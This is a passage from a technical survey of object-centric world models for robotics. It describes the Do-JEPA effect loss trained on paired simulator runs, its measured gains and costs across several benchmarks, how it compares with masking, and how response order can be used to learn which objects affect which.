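Hiding a ball changes the predictor's input but not what the ball does. Resani and Shi's Do-JEPA, from September 2026, instead changes what happens. As described earlier, they start two simulations from the same saved moment. The robot takes an action a in one of them and a reference action r, such as not moving, in the other. The new part of the training loss is

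‖ (ẑ^a − ẑ^r) − (z^a − z^r) ‖²

where z^a and z^r are the representations of the two true futures, and ẑ^a and ẑ^r are the forecasts. The loss compares the predicted effect of the action with its true effect.

Suppose A and B are both at rest, half a metre apart. In one run a robot sets A rolling toward B at 1 m/s, and in the other the robot does nothing. After one second, B has moved half a metre in the first run and not at all in the second. A predictor that extrapolates B's past motion predicts that B stays at rest in both runs, so it predicts no effect on B and has an effect loss of 0.25 m².

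In principle the effect loss adds no information, because a predictor that forecasts both runs perfectly also gets the difference right. But if e^a and e^r are the errors of the two forecasts, the effect loss equals ‖e^a − e^r‖², so it penalises only errors that differ between the runs and cancels any noise the runs share. If the same random jitter moves B by 10 cm in both runs, it adds 0.01 m² to the ordinary loss for each run but nothing to the effect loss. As shown earlier, noise of that size can outweigh the whole reduction in loss from predicting rare collisions.

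Running the simulator twice also produces more data, which might help by itself. Resani and Shi therefore trained a control on the same pairs, treating each run as an ordinary example and never comparing the two.

They first fine-tuned LeWorldModel, a network that represents each frame as a single vector, on 10,000 pairs from Push-T. In half of the pairs, the action moved the block. The effect loss lowered the error in predicted effects on new pairs of the same kind by 28.4% compared with the control. Results were similar for all three random seeds. The error in ordinary forecasts also fell.

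These errors are distances in each network's own internal representation. When Resani and Shi converted the effects into movements of the block, the improvement was much smaller. In pairs where the block moved, the error fell by 7.0%. For one seed, it fell from 13.78 to 13.00 pixels, still above the 12.63-pixel error from predicting that the block wouldn't move. By the ratio E used earlier, where 1 is no better than predicting no effect, the improved model scores about 1.06.

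The results were better when both training and testing used action sequences from real demonstrations, instead of actions chosen to hit or miss the block: the effect loss lowered the error in the block's predicted movement by 13.5%. Errors were 10–12 pixels, compared with 19.7 for predicting no movement, so E was roughly 0.3. But a model trained with the effect loss on the artificial actions did about 6% worse than its control on the demonstration sequences. The benefit evidently depends on training with the kinds of actions the model will be tested on.

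### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Emphasising differences between two runs can make forecasts worse, because an error that appears in both runs adds nothing to the effect loss. Resani and Shi found this in CausalWorld, a simulator in which a robot finger pushes a block. They trained models from scratch and tested them on blocks with new masses and friction. The effect loss lowered the error in predicted effects by about 20%, but the error in ordinary forecasts was 51–53% higher than the control's. The models also became slightly worse at telling whether an action would move the block.

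Adding the effect loss only after ordinary training avoided most of the increase in ordinary error. When Resani and Shi fine-tuned the finished control models with it, ordinary error changed by between −4% and +2%, while the error in predicted effects was still about 13% lower under the new physics. Training from scratch with the effect loss at a quarter of its original weight raised ordinary error by about 10% and kept roughly two-thirds of the benefit.

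Better effect predictions didn't lead to better planning. Fine-tuning LeWorldModel on the pairs reduced its success rate in Push-T from 94% to 54% with the effect loss and to 58% without it, so the fine-tuning itself caused most of the drop. Resani and Shi prevented the drop by freezing the original predictor and adding a small correction to it. Over 600 episodes, the corrected model succeeded 87.7% of the time and the original 87.8%.

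### Masking and intervention compared

Resani and Shi also compared Do-JEPA with their own version of Causal-JEPA's masking, using Causal-JEPA's frozen Push-T slots. During training, a pattern in the image border correlated with how the robot was about to touch the block. They reversed this correlation for testing. The last column gives the probability that a model predicts a larger effect for a pair in which the block moves than for one in which it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

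| Training method | Error in ordinary forecasts | Error in effects when the block moves | Detects whether the block moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 39.0 px | 20.3 px | 0.49 |
| Control with both runs, no effect loss | 24.9 px | 16.8 px | 0.67 |
| Do-JEPA | 27.2 px | 17.9 px | 0.69 |

Do-JEPA beat masking on all three measures, but the control had lower errors than Do-JEPA and was only slightly worse at detecting whether the block would move. Most of the advantage over masking therefore came from the additional data, which included both runs and copies of the scenes with different border patterns.

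This experiment is also the most direct test available of whether masking makes forecasts respond to interactions when the history is visible. The robot can affect the block only through contact, so a model that handled contact well should predict larger effects when the block moves. The masked model did no better than chance. In a single-seed comparison, an unmasked model did about as well as the masked one (an effect error of 21.1 pixels, against 21.3). This result counts against the idea that masking is enough, but it comes from a reimplementation, and the reversed border pattern may have harmed both models. Nam and colleagues found that masking helped planning considerably, in tests without such a reversal.

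### Learning which object affects which

Paired runs can also indicate how an effect spreads. If object A starts to respond to an action one frame before object B does, A may have caused B's response. Resani and Shi used this order to train the connections between objects in a synthetic system of four objects in a ring, where each object affects the next. The model recovered exactly the four true connections with all three seeds. Without this training, nearly all possible connections were open.

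The method requires frames close enough together in time. If A hits B and B hits C between two frames, B and C appear to respond at the same time, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether B or A set C in motion. In a larger ring of six objects, the agreement between learned and true connections fell from 0.999 to 0.337 (1 is perfect) when four steps of the chain happened within one frame. Prediction error hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem.

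Training a model to respond only to the right objects may not teach it to predict how they will move. In PHYRE, a model trained to identify which objects would respond to an added ball did this much better than its control, but it predicted their motion less accurately. On average, its predictions pointed slightly in the wrong direction.

Resani and Shi tried to reduce reliance on irrelevant cues by changing a feature with no physical effect, such as the border pattern, and penalising any change in the forecast. When the model received positions directly, the penalty lowered error under a reversed correlation by 44% and 55% for the two seeds not used to choose its weight. The penalty also raised ordinary error by about 4%. With representations learned from images, the same kind of penalty made forecasts less accurate, because small differences in a representation can correspond to large differences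 in position.

### Where exact pairs are available

All of these paired methods need a simulator that can save and restore its complete state. In an early version of one experiment, Resani and Shi restored the objects' positions but not the simulator's record of contacts, and repeated runs no longer matched. Two trials with a real robot never start from exactly the same state or share the same noise, so the difference between them is an unreliable measure of the action's effect. Recordings of traffic or pedestrians have no second run to compare.

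Masking has no such requirement and works on any video that an encoder can divide into objects. A developer without a suitable simulator could train with masking, then use edited scenes to check whether the forecasts depend on the other objects.

Simulated pairs might also improve forecasts of real scenes, as training on the effects of removing simulated pedestrians did in the crowd experiments described earlier. Do-JEPA changes an action instead of removing an object, but the same saved state would allow either. Deleting B just before contact and training on the change in A's path would directly penalise extrapolation, because a predictor that ignores B predicts no change.
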